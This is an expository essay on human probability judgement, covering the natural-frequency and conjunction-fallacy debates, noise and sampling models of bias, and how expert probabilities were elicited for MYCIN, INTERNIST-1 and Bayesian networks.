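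In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reported that people reasoned correctly in about half of such problems with natural frequencies, roughly three times as often as with percentages. In 1996, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported about 75% correct. These results made natural frequencies seem like a nearly complete fix for the errors.

Later results were less impressive. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of twenty years of this research to try to reconcile them. In the version published in 2017, 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three quarters still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies.

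*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examined the mistakes of people who failed such problems. Many had converted the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers.

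Researchers disagree about why counts help. One theory, which *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* calls the natural frequency hypothesis, is that human minds evolved to reason with counts because people have always learned from one case after another. The rival theory is that counts make it easy for people to see which groups lie inside which, which helps them reason out the answer. Kahneman and Tversky preferred the second explanation for Cosmides and Tooby's results and called the evolutionary one speculative.

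Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, tested the two theories by looking at differences between people. If the mind handles counts automatically, as the ecological rationality theory holds, how carefully someone thinks shouldn't matter much. But individual differences in thinking did predict who solved the problems. That fits the nested sets theory better, and so does Chapman and Liu's result.

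Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that people make errors when estimating frequencies. They asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the second-last letter. Every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that place, but the median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, so the error is an example of the availability heuristic. Gigerenzer replied that if people answered the two questions at different times, with other tasks in between, they hadn't really contradicted themselves.

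The two sides also disagreed about whether experience teaches people base rates. In an experiment published in 1988, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose 250 imaginary patients and told them the right answer after each one. One disease was three times as common as the other. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people later made their estimates with "no regard" for this difference. Gigerenzer pointed out that Gluck and Bower had concluded that people underused the base rate but didn't ignore it.

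The engineers and lawyers problem gave much the same result. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the descriptions themselves, so that they could see the draw was random, people used the base rates more. But for all six informative descriptions, their answers still differed from the correct figure by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, each time in the direction that representativeness predicts.

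### An experiment designed by both sides

The word "and" is ambiguous too. "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is a friend or a colleague, not only people who are both. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way, they are right to think that this group is larger than the group of bank tellers.

In an experiment reported in their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. When the same students estimated the numbers of bank tellers and of feminist bank tellers, 64% followed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups made the two estimates, the median answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for "bank tellers and active feminists". So asking for counts didn't prevent the error when each person estimated only one of the numbers.

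Ralph Hertwig repeated this in Munich and got the same result. But when he changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate fell from 337 to 125, slightly below the 132 for bank tellers alone. Thirty percent of the people who saw the original phrase asked what "and" meant.

Instead of exchanging more replies, Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, called this an adversarial collaboration. (They thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke and two opponents had already done something similar.)

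Hertwig and Kahneman both accepted "bank tellers and are feminists" as a phrase that could only mean women who are both. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. The experiments differed in the number of filler items, extra categories such as high school teachers that participants also had to estimate.

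| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction was right in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed dropping the filler, and the error disappeared with the clearer phrase, as he had predicted. Kahneman responded by proposing more fillers and a ranking task, and the error returned. Neither man had expected the fillers to matter so much.

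Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that fillers encourage people to compare categories, and that this makes the error more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Hertwig noted that the fillers in the last experiment had lowered the estimates for bank tellers while barely changing those for the clearer phrase, so a researcher could produce or remove the error by choosing different fillers. Kahneman thought that people who compare categories rely on resemblance, whereas people who see only one phrase pay attention to its meaning. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people set representativeness aside under some conditions.

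A much larger replication has since weakened Hertwig's best result. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,032 people and found the error for Linda but not for James. It used no fillers, as in the experiment that had supported Hertwig. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 for the clearer phrase. Since removing the ambiguity made no difference, it probably wasn't causing the error. It's also unlikely that many people read "and" as "or", because that reading should have produced an estimate at least as high as the one for feminists alone, which averaged 58.

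Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, had reached a similar conclusion after using a procedure from Hertwig to check how people understood "and". The missing effect for James remains a problem for both sides, because a theory of the error should predict which descriptions will produce it.

### Are the heuristics too vague?

Gigerenzer thought this lack of predictions was the most serious fault in Kahneman and Tversky's work. A psychologist can blame representativeness when people give base rates too little weight and anchoring when they give them too much, so neither result can count against the theory. He compared the heuristics to inkblots, in which researchers see whatever they like.

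Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness doesn't need a definition in advance, because researchers can measure it. They had measured it for Tom W., where the rankings by resemblance and by probability nearly matched but could have differed. They also pointed out that the principles of Gestalt psychology, such as the tendency to see similar things as a group, have been useful for decades although they don't predict what people will see in every picture.

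This is a good defence of the claim that people judge probability by resemblance in such problems. It leaves open when they will do so and when they will use anchoring or availability instead, which was the other half of Gigerenzer's complaint.

Others have since made representativeness more precise. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed measuring how representative evidence e is of a hypothesis h by

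log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the amount the evidence adds to the log-odds. Someone who judges by representativeness would then be reporting how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, without accounting for how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

Tentori and her colleagues tested a closely related idea in 2013. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked which was most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Even violinists are more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so people misled by the probability of the added detail should choose the umbrella. But the violin degree is evidence for giving music lessons and has little to do with umbrellas, so people misled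 by that evidence should choose the music lessons. Of the wrong answers, 83% were for the music lessons, as the idea predicted and contrary to several rival theories.

In a 2016 study, Tentori's group also found that people judge how strongly evidence supports a claim more accurately than they judge how probable the claim is. The group surveyed 200 students at University College London about whether they could ski, liked cigars and so on, which gave the true frequencies for men and women. Other students then judged how probable each thing was for a man or a woman, and how much knowing the person's sex should change one's mind about it. When these students returned about a week later, their judgements of support had also changed less than their judgements of probability.

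### Simple rules in the right environment

Gigerenzer and his colleagues wanted to replace the heuristics with exact rules and judge each rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, since no rule is good or bad everywhere. They call a rule ecologically rational if it works well in that environment, even if it doesn't satisfy the laws of probability.

Their best-known example is the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognizes only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Suppose you recognize 50 of 100 cities, the recognized city is larger in 80% of the pairs where you recognize only one, you are right 60% of the time when you recognize both, and you toss a coin when you recognize neither.

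| What you recognize | Share of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One city | 50.5% | 80% |
| Both cities | 24.7% | 60% |
| Neither city | 24.7% | 50% |

Overall, you would be right about 68% of the time. Someone who recognized all 100 cities but otherwise knew no more than you would be right only 60% of the time, because she could never use the rule. Knowing less can therefore help, but only if people hear more about large cities than small ones. If recognition predicted size no better than a coin toss, you would be right 52% of the time.

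This is close to the availability heuristic. People hear about large cities more often, so familiarity is a good guide to size. They also hear about homicide more often than diabetes, so familiarity misleads them about which kills more people. Gigerenzer chose examples where the environment makes the rule work, while Kahneman and Tversky chose ones where it doesn't. Problems chosen because people fail them don't show how often people fail in general. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* argues that measuring how well people reason in general requires testing them under the conditions in which they usually reason.

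Kahneman was not convinced by the simple rules. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, found only one substantive comment on them in Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a note. There Kahneman argues that the mind does not need to ignore information, because it can process a great deal at once. For example, someone comparing the sizes of two cities who recognizes one and knows that it is small will sensibly guess that the other is larger.

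### How much do the two sides disagree?

Kahneman and Tversky suspected that they and Gigerenzer disagreed less about psychology than it seemed. If he meant that using counts sometimes reduces some of the errors, they agreed and had reported this in 1983. Gigerenzer said he had never claimed frequency judgements were always right, and that his theories predicted when those judgements would be wrong.

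The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop made a similar case in *Ending the Rationality Wars*. They argued that, leaving aside the rhetoric, one side's claim that people get many problems wrong is compatible with the other side's claim that people reason well when problems come in a form that suits them.

Critics who blame the questions are largely right about the experiments. Both sides accept that people underuse base rates in some problems, that most people break the conjunction rule in the original Linda question, and that putting the problems in terms of counts reduces both errors. That agreement doesn't settle what the results show about people in general. Gigerenzer (2018) still objected that behavioural economists blame the human mind whenever people depart from a theory of rational choice, when the fault may be in the theory. But some biases also appear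 outside the laboratory. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found overreaction to weak evidence in sports betting and financial markets as well as in experiments.

Someone who needs an expert's probabilities for a Bayesian network can leave much of this debate unsettled. The numbers have to obey the rules of probability even if a one-off event doesn't really have a probability, because the program combines them by those rules and its answers won't make sense otherwise. An expert who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" will give the wrong number for the network's table, whether or not she is being irrational.

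The cause of an error matters because it determines the remedy. Better wording will fix the error if the expert misunderstood the question, but it won't be enough if she understood it and judged by resemblance. The experiments suggest both happen, so a modeller should define the terms and still check the answers.

The modeller should also state the reference class: "Of 100 pumps of this model, five to ten years old and in normal use, how many will fail within a year?" This also makes it harder to confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A), because the question specifies which group to start from. But the large improvement on the disease problem isn't a reason to expect equally large gains here. Counts help people combine a base rate with a test result, and the program does that for the expert. Counts also don't improve the expert's memory, and the people who badly misjudged the causes of death were already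 estimating numbers of deaths.

Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with separate groups are more relevant to eliciting probabilities from experts than Gigerenzer allowed. He was right that no participant contradicted herself. But an expert who fills in a large network may answer hundreds of questions over several days, which puts her in much the same position as someone who sees only one version of the Linda question. The Stanford students mostly followed the conjunction rule when they could compare the two groups of women, so a modeller can avoid some errors by putting related questions next to each other.

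## Can random noise in the mind explain the errors?

Random noise can produce errors that tend in one direction. People might count cases in memory just as a statistician would, but misremember some of them at random. When an event is rare, these mistakes don't cancel out, because there are far more chances to wrongly count a case where it didn't happen than to miss one where it did. The estimate is therefore too high on average.

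### Misreading memories

The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts turned this idea into a model. In the version that Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe, someone who wants to know how often it snows goes through the days she remembers. Each memory has a marker for "snow" or "no snow", and she misreads a marker with probability d. If it snowed on a share p of the days, she counts a day as snowy either because it snowed and she read the marker correctly, or because it didn't and she misread it. Her average estimate is

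p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

If p is 1% and d is 0.1, this gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.108, or 10.8%. Out of 1,000 days, she counts 9 of the 10 snowy days and 99 of the 990 others as snowy, just as a medical test for a rare disease produces mostly false positives.

At the other end of the scale, 99% becomes 89.2%, while 50% stays where it is. The noise pulls estimates towards 50%, which is the conservatism Edwards found. It also makes separate probabilities add up to more than 100% when there are more than two possibilities. A detective with three equally likely suspects will give each of them 36.7% on average, a total of 110%. With ten suspects the total is 180%. With two it is always 100%, because every case he wrongly takes from one suspect goes to the other. Support theory predicts the same pattern, but here it follows from d alone.

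The p in the formula is the share of cases in memory, which may differ from the share in the world. Noise alone can't explain why people thought homicide killed more Americans than diabetes, because the formula always gives the event with the higher p the higher average estimate. But the model is compatible with availability, since someone who has read about hundreds of murders has an inaccurate p even before noise affects her estimate.

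### Sums in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts tested the model with a sum that should come to zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

This is a law of probability, because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice. If you put the noisy averages into it, the two added d's cancel the two subtracted ones. What remains is 1 − 2d times the original sum, which is still zero. For example:

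| | Cloudy | Cold | Cloudy and cold | Cloudy or cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days in memory | 60% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Average estimate if d = 0.1 | 58% | 34% | 26% | 66% |

All four estimates are wrong, yet 58 + 34 − 26 − 66 = 0.

In the first experiment, 83 people each estimated such probabilities for 12 pairs of Irish weather events. The sum, which should be zero, averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though 49% of the answers for "A and B" broke the conjunction rule. Individual sums varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27. In a second experiment with 66 people, the sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should also be zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasize the combined average of −0.01, but it is that small only because the two averages nearly cancel out.

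Sums in which some noise remains are better evidence. Under the model, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should average d instead of zero. Four sums of this type had averages between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two others, which should average 2d, averaged 48.7 and 52.7 points.

A heuristic such as averaging could also explain the cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that any heuristic that made these sums come out right would amount to following probability theory. Suppose people estimate "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with a weight of 80% on the lower one, and "A or B" with a weight of 80% on the higher one. For 60% and 30%, they would say 36% and 54%. Those also add up to 90%, so the sum is zero, although averaging is the wrong way to combine probabilities. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) accept that an averaging model predicts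 zero too. Their better argument against averaging is that it implies people will break the conjunction rule at least half the time for nearly every pair of events, and for some pairs fewer than 10% do.

### A few imagined cases

People may also have too few cases to count. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stand might imagine a single throw. If it succeeds, the share of successes is 100%, which is a silly estimate. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people allow for this by adding a small number β to the successes and to the failures. If S of the N imagined throws succeed,

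estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3. The average estimate for an event of probability p is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This is Costello and Watts's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). With eight cases and β = 1, d is 0.1, so 1% again becomes 10.8%, this time without any errors of memory.

The adjustment usually makes estimates more accurate. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the average squared difference between the estimate and p is 1/(6N) for the raw share and 1/(6(N + 2)) for the adjusted estimate with β = 1. With one imagined case, the adjustment reduces this error from 0.167 to 0.056. It sacrifices coherence, but people who imagine new cases for every question would rarely be coherent anyway.

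However, this is an average over all values of p. For an event with a probability of 1% and eight imagined cases, the adjusted estimate has about eight times the squared error of the raw share. An expert on rare failures would do better not to adjust. Zhu and colleagues also admit that it is inconsistent to use the same β for single events and for conjunctions. If people chose their starting assumptions consistently, their average estimates would be coherent, and the model would no longer explain the errors.

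Using few cases can be sensible in itself. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that you would need more than 25,000 to be almost certain of getting within 2 percentage points. But the first few are the most useful. In the example with β = 1, the average squared error is 0.083 with no cases, 0.017 with eight and 0.002 with 98. If each case costs some amount c in time and effort, on the same scale as the error, the best number to imagine is given by

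N + 2 = 1/√(6c)

If each case takes 1/600 off the value of the result, it is best to stop at eight. This is an example of resource rationality, which judges a way of thinking by the value of its results minus the resources it uses.

If people balance accuracy against effort in this way, they should imagine more cases when more is at stake. Some evidence suggests they do. When one of two answers is right 70% of the time, people often choose it on about 70% of trials instead of every time, as if they had imagined one case on each trial and chosen that answer. They choose the more likely answer more often when the reward is larger. But paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, so saving effort doesn't explain every bias.

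The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict different estimates of conditional probabilities, which fill most of a Bayesian network's tables. One example is the disease that affects 1% of people and the test that detects 80% of cases, with d = 0.1. In Costello and Watts's noise model, someone estimating the 80% first picks out the people she remembers as sick. Of every 108 she picks, 99 were actually healthy, so her estimate averages only about 23%. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only sick people, and her estimate averages 74%.

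Zhu and colleagues tested the two models on pairs of weather words, such as "icy" and "frosty", for which they make different predictions. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of 59 people, and of 52 of 84 in another experiment with less closely related words. But when the researchers fitted individual answers and allowed for large numbers of imagined cases, the noise model did as well or better. It could also borrow the sampler's treatment of conditional probabilities, so it is still unclear whether misreading or caution causes the pull towards 50%. (*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, from 2024, discusses both models as explanations of similar errors by language models.)

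### Linda again

Noise can easily reverse the order of two estimates when the probabilities are close together. Suppose that 5% of the women like Linda in someone's memory are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With d = 0.1, that person's estimates will average 14% and 13.2%. Individual estimates scatter around these averages, so the estimate for feminist bank tellers will often be higher.

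This would also explain why people made more errors about Mr F. when the question gave his own age than when it gave Mr G.'s. Most men who have had a heart attack are over 55, so nearly as many men fit both descriptions as have had a heart attack. Mr F.'s heart attack doesn't make Mr G., an unrelated man, any more likely to be over 55, so that combination is less likely and harder to confuse with the heart attack alone.

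Other evidence suggests that representativeness is not the only cause. In 1991, Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found the error just as often in questions about aliens on imaginary planets, about whom people have no stereotypes. They found it equally common when a question combined a fact about Linda with one about an unrelated man called Bill.

In the example, however, the average estimate is still higher for bank tellers (14%) than for feminist bank tellers (13.2%). If people misread single events and conjunctions equally often, no more than half of them should break the conjunction rule, but 85% did in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts at first replied that careful experiments generally find rates of about 50% or lower. In 2016 they added the assumption that people misread conjunctions slightly more often because they have to check two things. If d is 0.12 for feminist bank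 tellers and still 0.1 for bank tellers, the average estimate for feminist bank tellers rises to 15.0%, and a majority can make the error.

The extra noise is plausible. In another study, people estimated the shares of coloured shapes they had just seen, and their answers for combinations such as "red square" varied more and were less accurate than their answers for a single colour or shape. Costello and Watts also simulated error rates for 29 conjunctions from an earlier experiment, and the simulated rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. This close match isn't surprising, because the simulation used the real error rates as an input and searched for a suitable probability for each conjunction.

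The simulation still didn't reproduce the largest errors. In one case, 84% of people broke the conjunction rule, compared with 66% in the simulation. People's average estimate was 21% for the less likely event and 42% for the conjunction. The simulated average for the conjunction was 22%, and a little extra noise can't explain a gap that large.

It's also odd that so many people make the error when they see both statements together. If they checked both against the same imagined women, the feminist bank tellers could never outnumber the bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only the totals from one question to the next, and that they may imagine fewer cases when they just have to choose between the statements.

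Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, offer a rival explanation, the confirmation account, in which people make the error when the evidence supports the added detail, however probable that detail is. The noise model implies that most of the wrong answers to their violinist problem should add the umbrella, because "mountaineer who owns an umbrella" is almost as probable as "mountaineer", but most of them added the music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person could ski and only 21% that the person had a driving licence, although people thought the licence more likely.

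Crupi and Tentori (2016) used these findings against Costello and Watts in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*. Costello and Watts had written that biases that noise couldn't explain would prove that people use heuristics. According to Zhu and colleagues, the noise model can reproduce the finding with the right settings, but the basic Bayesian sampler can't.

The confirmation account also has problems. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 people about five scenarios, including Linda and the violinist. People who thought the evidence supported the added detail more strongly were not significantly more likely to make the error. However, the evidence supported the detail in all five scenarios, so the study compared strong support with weaker support, whereas Tentori and colleagues had compared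 support with almost none.

Music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella in a conversation about a violinist. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) reports experiments in which people made more errors when a detail was made more relevant, even though its probability and the support for it stayed the same. So the violinist result shows that the detail's probability isn't enough to explain the error, but it doesn't show that support is the cause. Noise is still a good explanation for frequent reversals of close probabilities, but it doesn't explain well why large majorities make the error.

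### Leaning towards 50% and still overconfident

If people's estimates lean towards 50%, people should be underconfident. Yet they are usually overconfident about hard questions, and the ranges they give are too narrow. Costello and Watts list the hard-easy effect and base-rate neglect among the biases their model doesn't address.

Part of the conflict arises because the noise formula and a calibration curve measure different things. The formula gives people's average answer for events with a given probability, while the curve shows how often events happen when people give a particular answer. Suppose someone imagines only one case and uses a β of 0.27, a value Zhu and colleagues estimated from how often English speakers use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful". She says 82% if the event happens in the imagined case and 18% if it doesn't. For events with a 90% chance, her answers average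 76%, which is too low. But if events of every probability are equally common, the ones she rates at 82% happen only 67% of the time, so she is overconfident even though her average estimates lean towards 50%.

Small samples may also explain narrow ranges. Suppose an engineer imagines five possible lifetimes for a pump and gives the lowest and highest as her range. Even if her imagination is unbiased, the real lifetime is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the six values, so it will fall outside her range 2/6 of the time, or 33%. This is close to the 32% that Plous reported for 98% ranges, but that may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how many values those people imagined. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating that number from how much a person's answers vary.

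Imagined cases also tend to come in clusters. People asked to name animals, for example, often name related ones in a row. Five similar lifetimes would give an even narrower range. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampling model to such clusters and applies it to probabilities, ranges and confidence together.

### Undoing the pull

If noise or caution has pulled an expert's number towards 50%, a modeller can reverse the formula:

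p = (estimate − d) / (1 − 2d)

She can estimate d from the expert's own answers, by asking for sets of probabilities like the weather ones and seeing how much is left over on average. She shouldn't borrow it from another task, because Costello and Watts's estimates range from 0.05 for the shapes to about 0.25 for the weather. Small mistakes in d matter most for rare events:

| Expert's estimate | Corrected with d = 0.08 | With d = 0.10 | With d = 0.12 |
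|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 78.6% | 80% | 81.6% |
| 10.8% | 3.3% | 1% | −1.6% |

The correction for 74% hardly changes with d, but the correction for 10.8% can more than triple or become impossible. Random scatter in a single answer causes the same problem, so the method works better on averages of many estimates than on one expert's figure for a rare fault.

The formula doesn't help if the expert has answered a different question. The physicians who said that a patient with a positive test had an 80% chance of disease should have said 7.5%. They had probably given the chance that a sick person tests positive, which doesn't take into account how rare the disease is. A pull towards 50% with d = 0.1 would have raised their average answer only to 16%, and even a stronger pull could not have raised it above 50%. A modeller who applies the formula to their 80% with the same d gets 87.5%, which is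 even further from the correct answer.

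## How do experts' probabilities get into a reasoning system?

A modeller needs to know how the program will use an expert's estimate of 80% before she corrects it. The number could be the share of sick people who test positive, or the share of people testing positive who are sick. It could also measure how much a positive test should change a doctor's mind. Diagnostic programs have used all three, and some builders asked experts for one and then treated the answer as another.

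### From counted cases to certainty factors

In 1971, surgeons in Leeds began testing a program that used Bayes' rule to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It took its probabilities from the records of earlier patients, so no expert had to estimate them. This worked because acute abdominal pain is common and most cases fall under a few diagnoses. A single surgical unit admitted 304 such patients in 11 months, and seven diagnoses covered 97% of them.

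Few other areas of medicine had records like these. In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan built MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, from rules that specialists gave them. Each rule had the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". The specialists described the connection with phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to", so Shortliffe and Buchanan gave each rule a number between −1 and 1, called a certainty factor.

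Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, stresses that a certainty factor measures a change in belief, not how strongly someone believes the hypothesis afterwards. For evidence E that makes a hypothesis H more probable, the original definition was

CF = (P(H|E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence raises the probability from 20% to 80%, it removes 60 of the 80 points of doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.75. When two rules supported the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them like this:

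CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95, because the second removes 90% of the doubt that the first leaves.

Shortliffe and Buchanan had considered ordinary probabilities. But programs that used Bayes' rule at the time usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings were independent once you knew which disease it was. Certainty factors were meant to avoid these assumptions.

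### Why certainty factors clash with probability

MYCIN ranked hypotheses by their certainty factors, but Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that this can put them in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second ranks higher even though it is less probable.

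The definition also makes the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1985 paper, Heckerman (2013) starts with a probability of 40% and adds one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5. The result is 41% if the favourable evidence comes first and 76% if it comes second. MYCIN's formulas for combining factors give the same answer in either order, so they don't follow from the definition.

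Heckerman found that the formulas follow from Bayes' rule if a certainty factor for favourable evidence is redefined as 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio). Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 then stand for likelihood ratios of 2 and 10, and their combined factor, 0.95, stands for 20, the product of the two ratios. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This assumption is stricter than the one certainty factors were meant to avoid.

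The two definitions can give very different values. In the example of the disease that affects 1% of people, a positive test has a certainty factor of 0.07 under the original definition and 0.875 under the one that makes the formula work.

The experts may not have been using either meaning. Shortliffe and Buchanan had noted that when a hypothesis is improbable before the evidence, its certainty factor is close to its probability afterwards. According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), another paper from the 1980s, this observation led MYCIN's builders to collect probabilities from experts and combine them as if they were changes in belief. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and either of two independent findings would raise its probability to 50%. Both together should raise it to 99%, but combining the two 50% probabilities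 as certainty factors gives only 0.75.

Combining certainty factors can also overstate the strength of the evidence. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a factor of 0.6, the three combine to 0.94. If all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, the total should be no higher than 0.6, but the formula cannot account for the shared source.

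Competing causes are another problem. Suppose one rule makes a burglar alarm evidence of a burglary, and another makes an earthquake evidence that the alarm has gone off. News of an earthquake will then increase the system's belief in a burglary, when it should reduce that belief by explaining the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't help, because that rule would also apply when nobody had heard an alarm. To get every case right, the builder would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

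The rule writers found the numbers hard to choose. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, reproduces emails from 1976 about Victor Yu, who was assigning factors to the meningitis rules in steps of 0.05. His colleague Bill Clancey objected that nobody had a "sure intuition" about how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Except for rules that were certain, most of the factors experts chose were close to 0.8 or 0.2. Some factors reflected how dangerous a mistake would be. The experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Fear of missing a case can similarly raise doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia.

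### Five-point weights

INTERNIST-1, which researchers in Pittsburgh developed in the 1970s, covered the whole of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and described more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain that the medical literature rarely contained the numbers they needed. They read what there was, consulted clinicians, and gave each finding two weights for each disease it can occur in:

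| Weight | Evoking strength: how strongly the finding points to the disease | Frequency: how many patients with the disease have the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to point to anything | (not used) |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause of it | Few |
| 2 | The disease causes a substantial minority of cases | A substantial minority |
| 3 | The disease is the most common cause | About half |
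| 4 | The disease is the overwhelming cause | A substantial majority |
| 5 | The finding proves the disease | Nearly all |

For alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients with the disease have one, but an evoking strength of 0 because many other illnesses also cause fever. Asking experts for both weights makes it harder for them to confuse P(finding|disease) with P(disease|finding).

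But INTERNIST-1 then converted the evoking strengths into points and added them up. Horvitz and Heckerman object that adding them treats each one as a change in belief, although the experts were asked how strongly they believed in the disease after seeing the finding. An evoking strength already depends on how common the disease is, so adding several of them counts the base rate several times. The program's successor, QMR, kept the frequency weights, and researchers later converted them into probabilities for a Bayesian network.

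Bayesian networks came into use in the late 1980s. They can use arrows to represent a shared source or a competing cause, and the program applies the base rate only once. Shortliffe himself came to favour them, and he and Heckerman conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that they overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

When data are plentiful, modellers now usually estimate a network's probabilities from them. Experts still supply many of the probabilities when cases are scarce, as with rare diseases, endangered species, forensic evidence and equipment that seldom fails. Even a large literature may not help much, because published studies hardly ever report the exact conditional probabilities that a network needs (Renooij, 2001, *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*).

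### How many numbers does a network need?

A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no causes needs a probability for every combination of causes, or 2ⁿ numbers. Three causes require 8 numbers and ten require 1,024, which is more than any expert can carefully estimate for one variable.

Noisy-OR reduces this to one number per cause. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own chance of producing the effect, whatever the other causes do. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

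P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The model multiplies the probabilities that each cause present fails to produce the effect. If two causes are present, and one alone would produce the effect 50% of the time and the other 80%, the effect occurs with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%. Most models also need a leak probability for causes they leave out, so a model with ten causes usually needs 11 numbers.

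Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from 1987, compares noisy-OR with an expert's own answers. The expert was a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years, and the network had about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. One variable was growth late in the season, which makes a tree more vulnerable to cold. Its causes were late pruning, late fertilizing and a warm autumn. The pathologist gave probabilities for all eight combinations. These are the four without late fertilizing:

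| Causes present | Expert | Noisy-OR with leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Warm autumn | 60% | 60% |
| Late pruning | 80% | 80% |
| Warm autumn and late pruning | 90% | 91% |

The first three rows agree because Henrion took those numbers from the expert. Only the last row tests the formula, and the difference is tiny.

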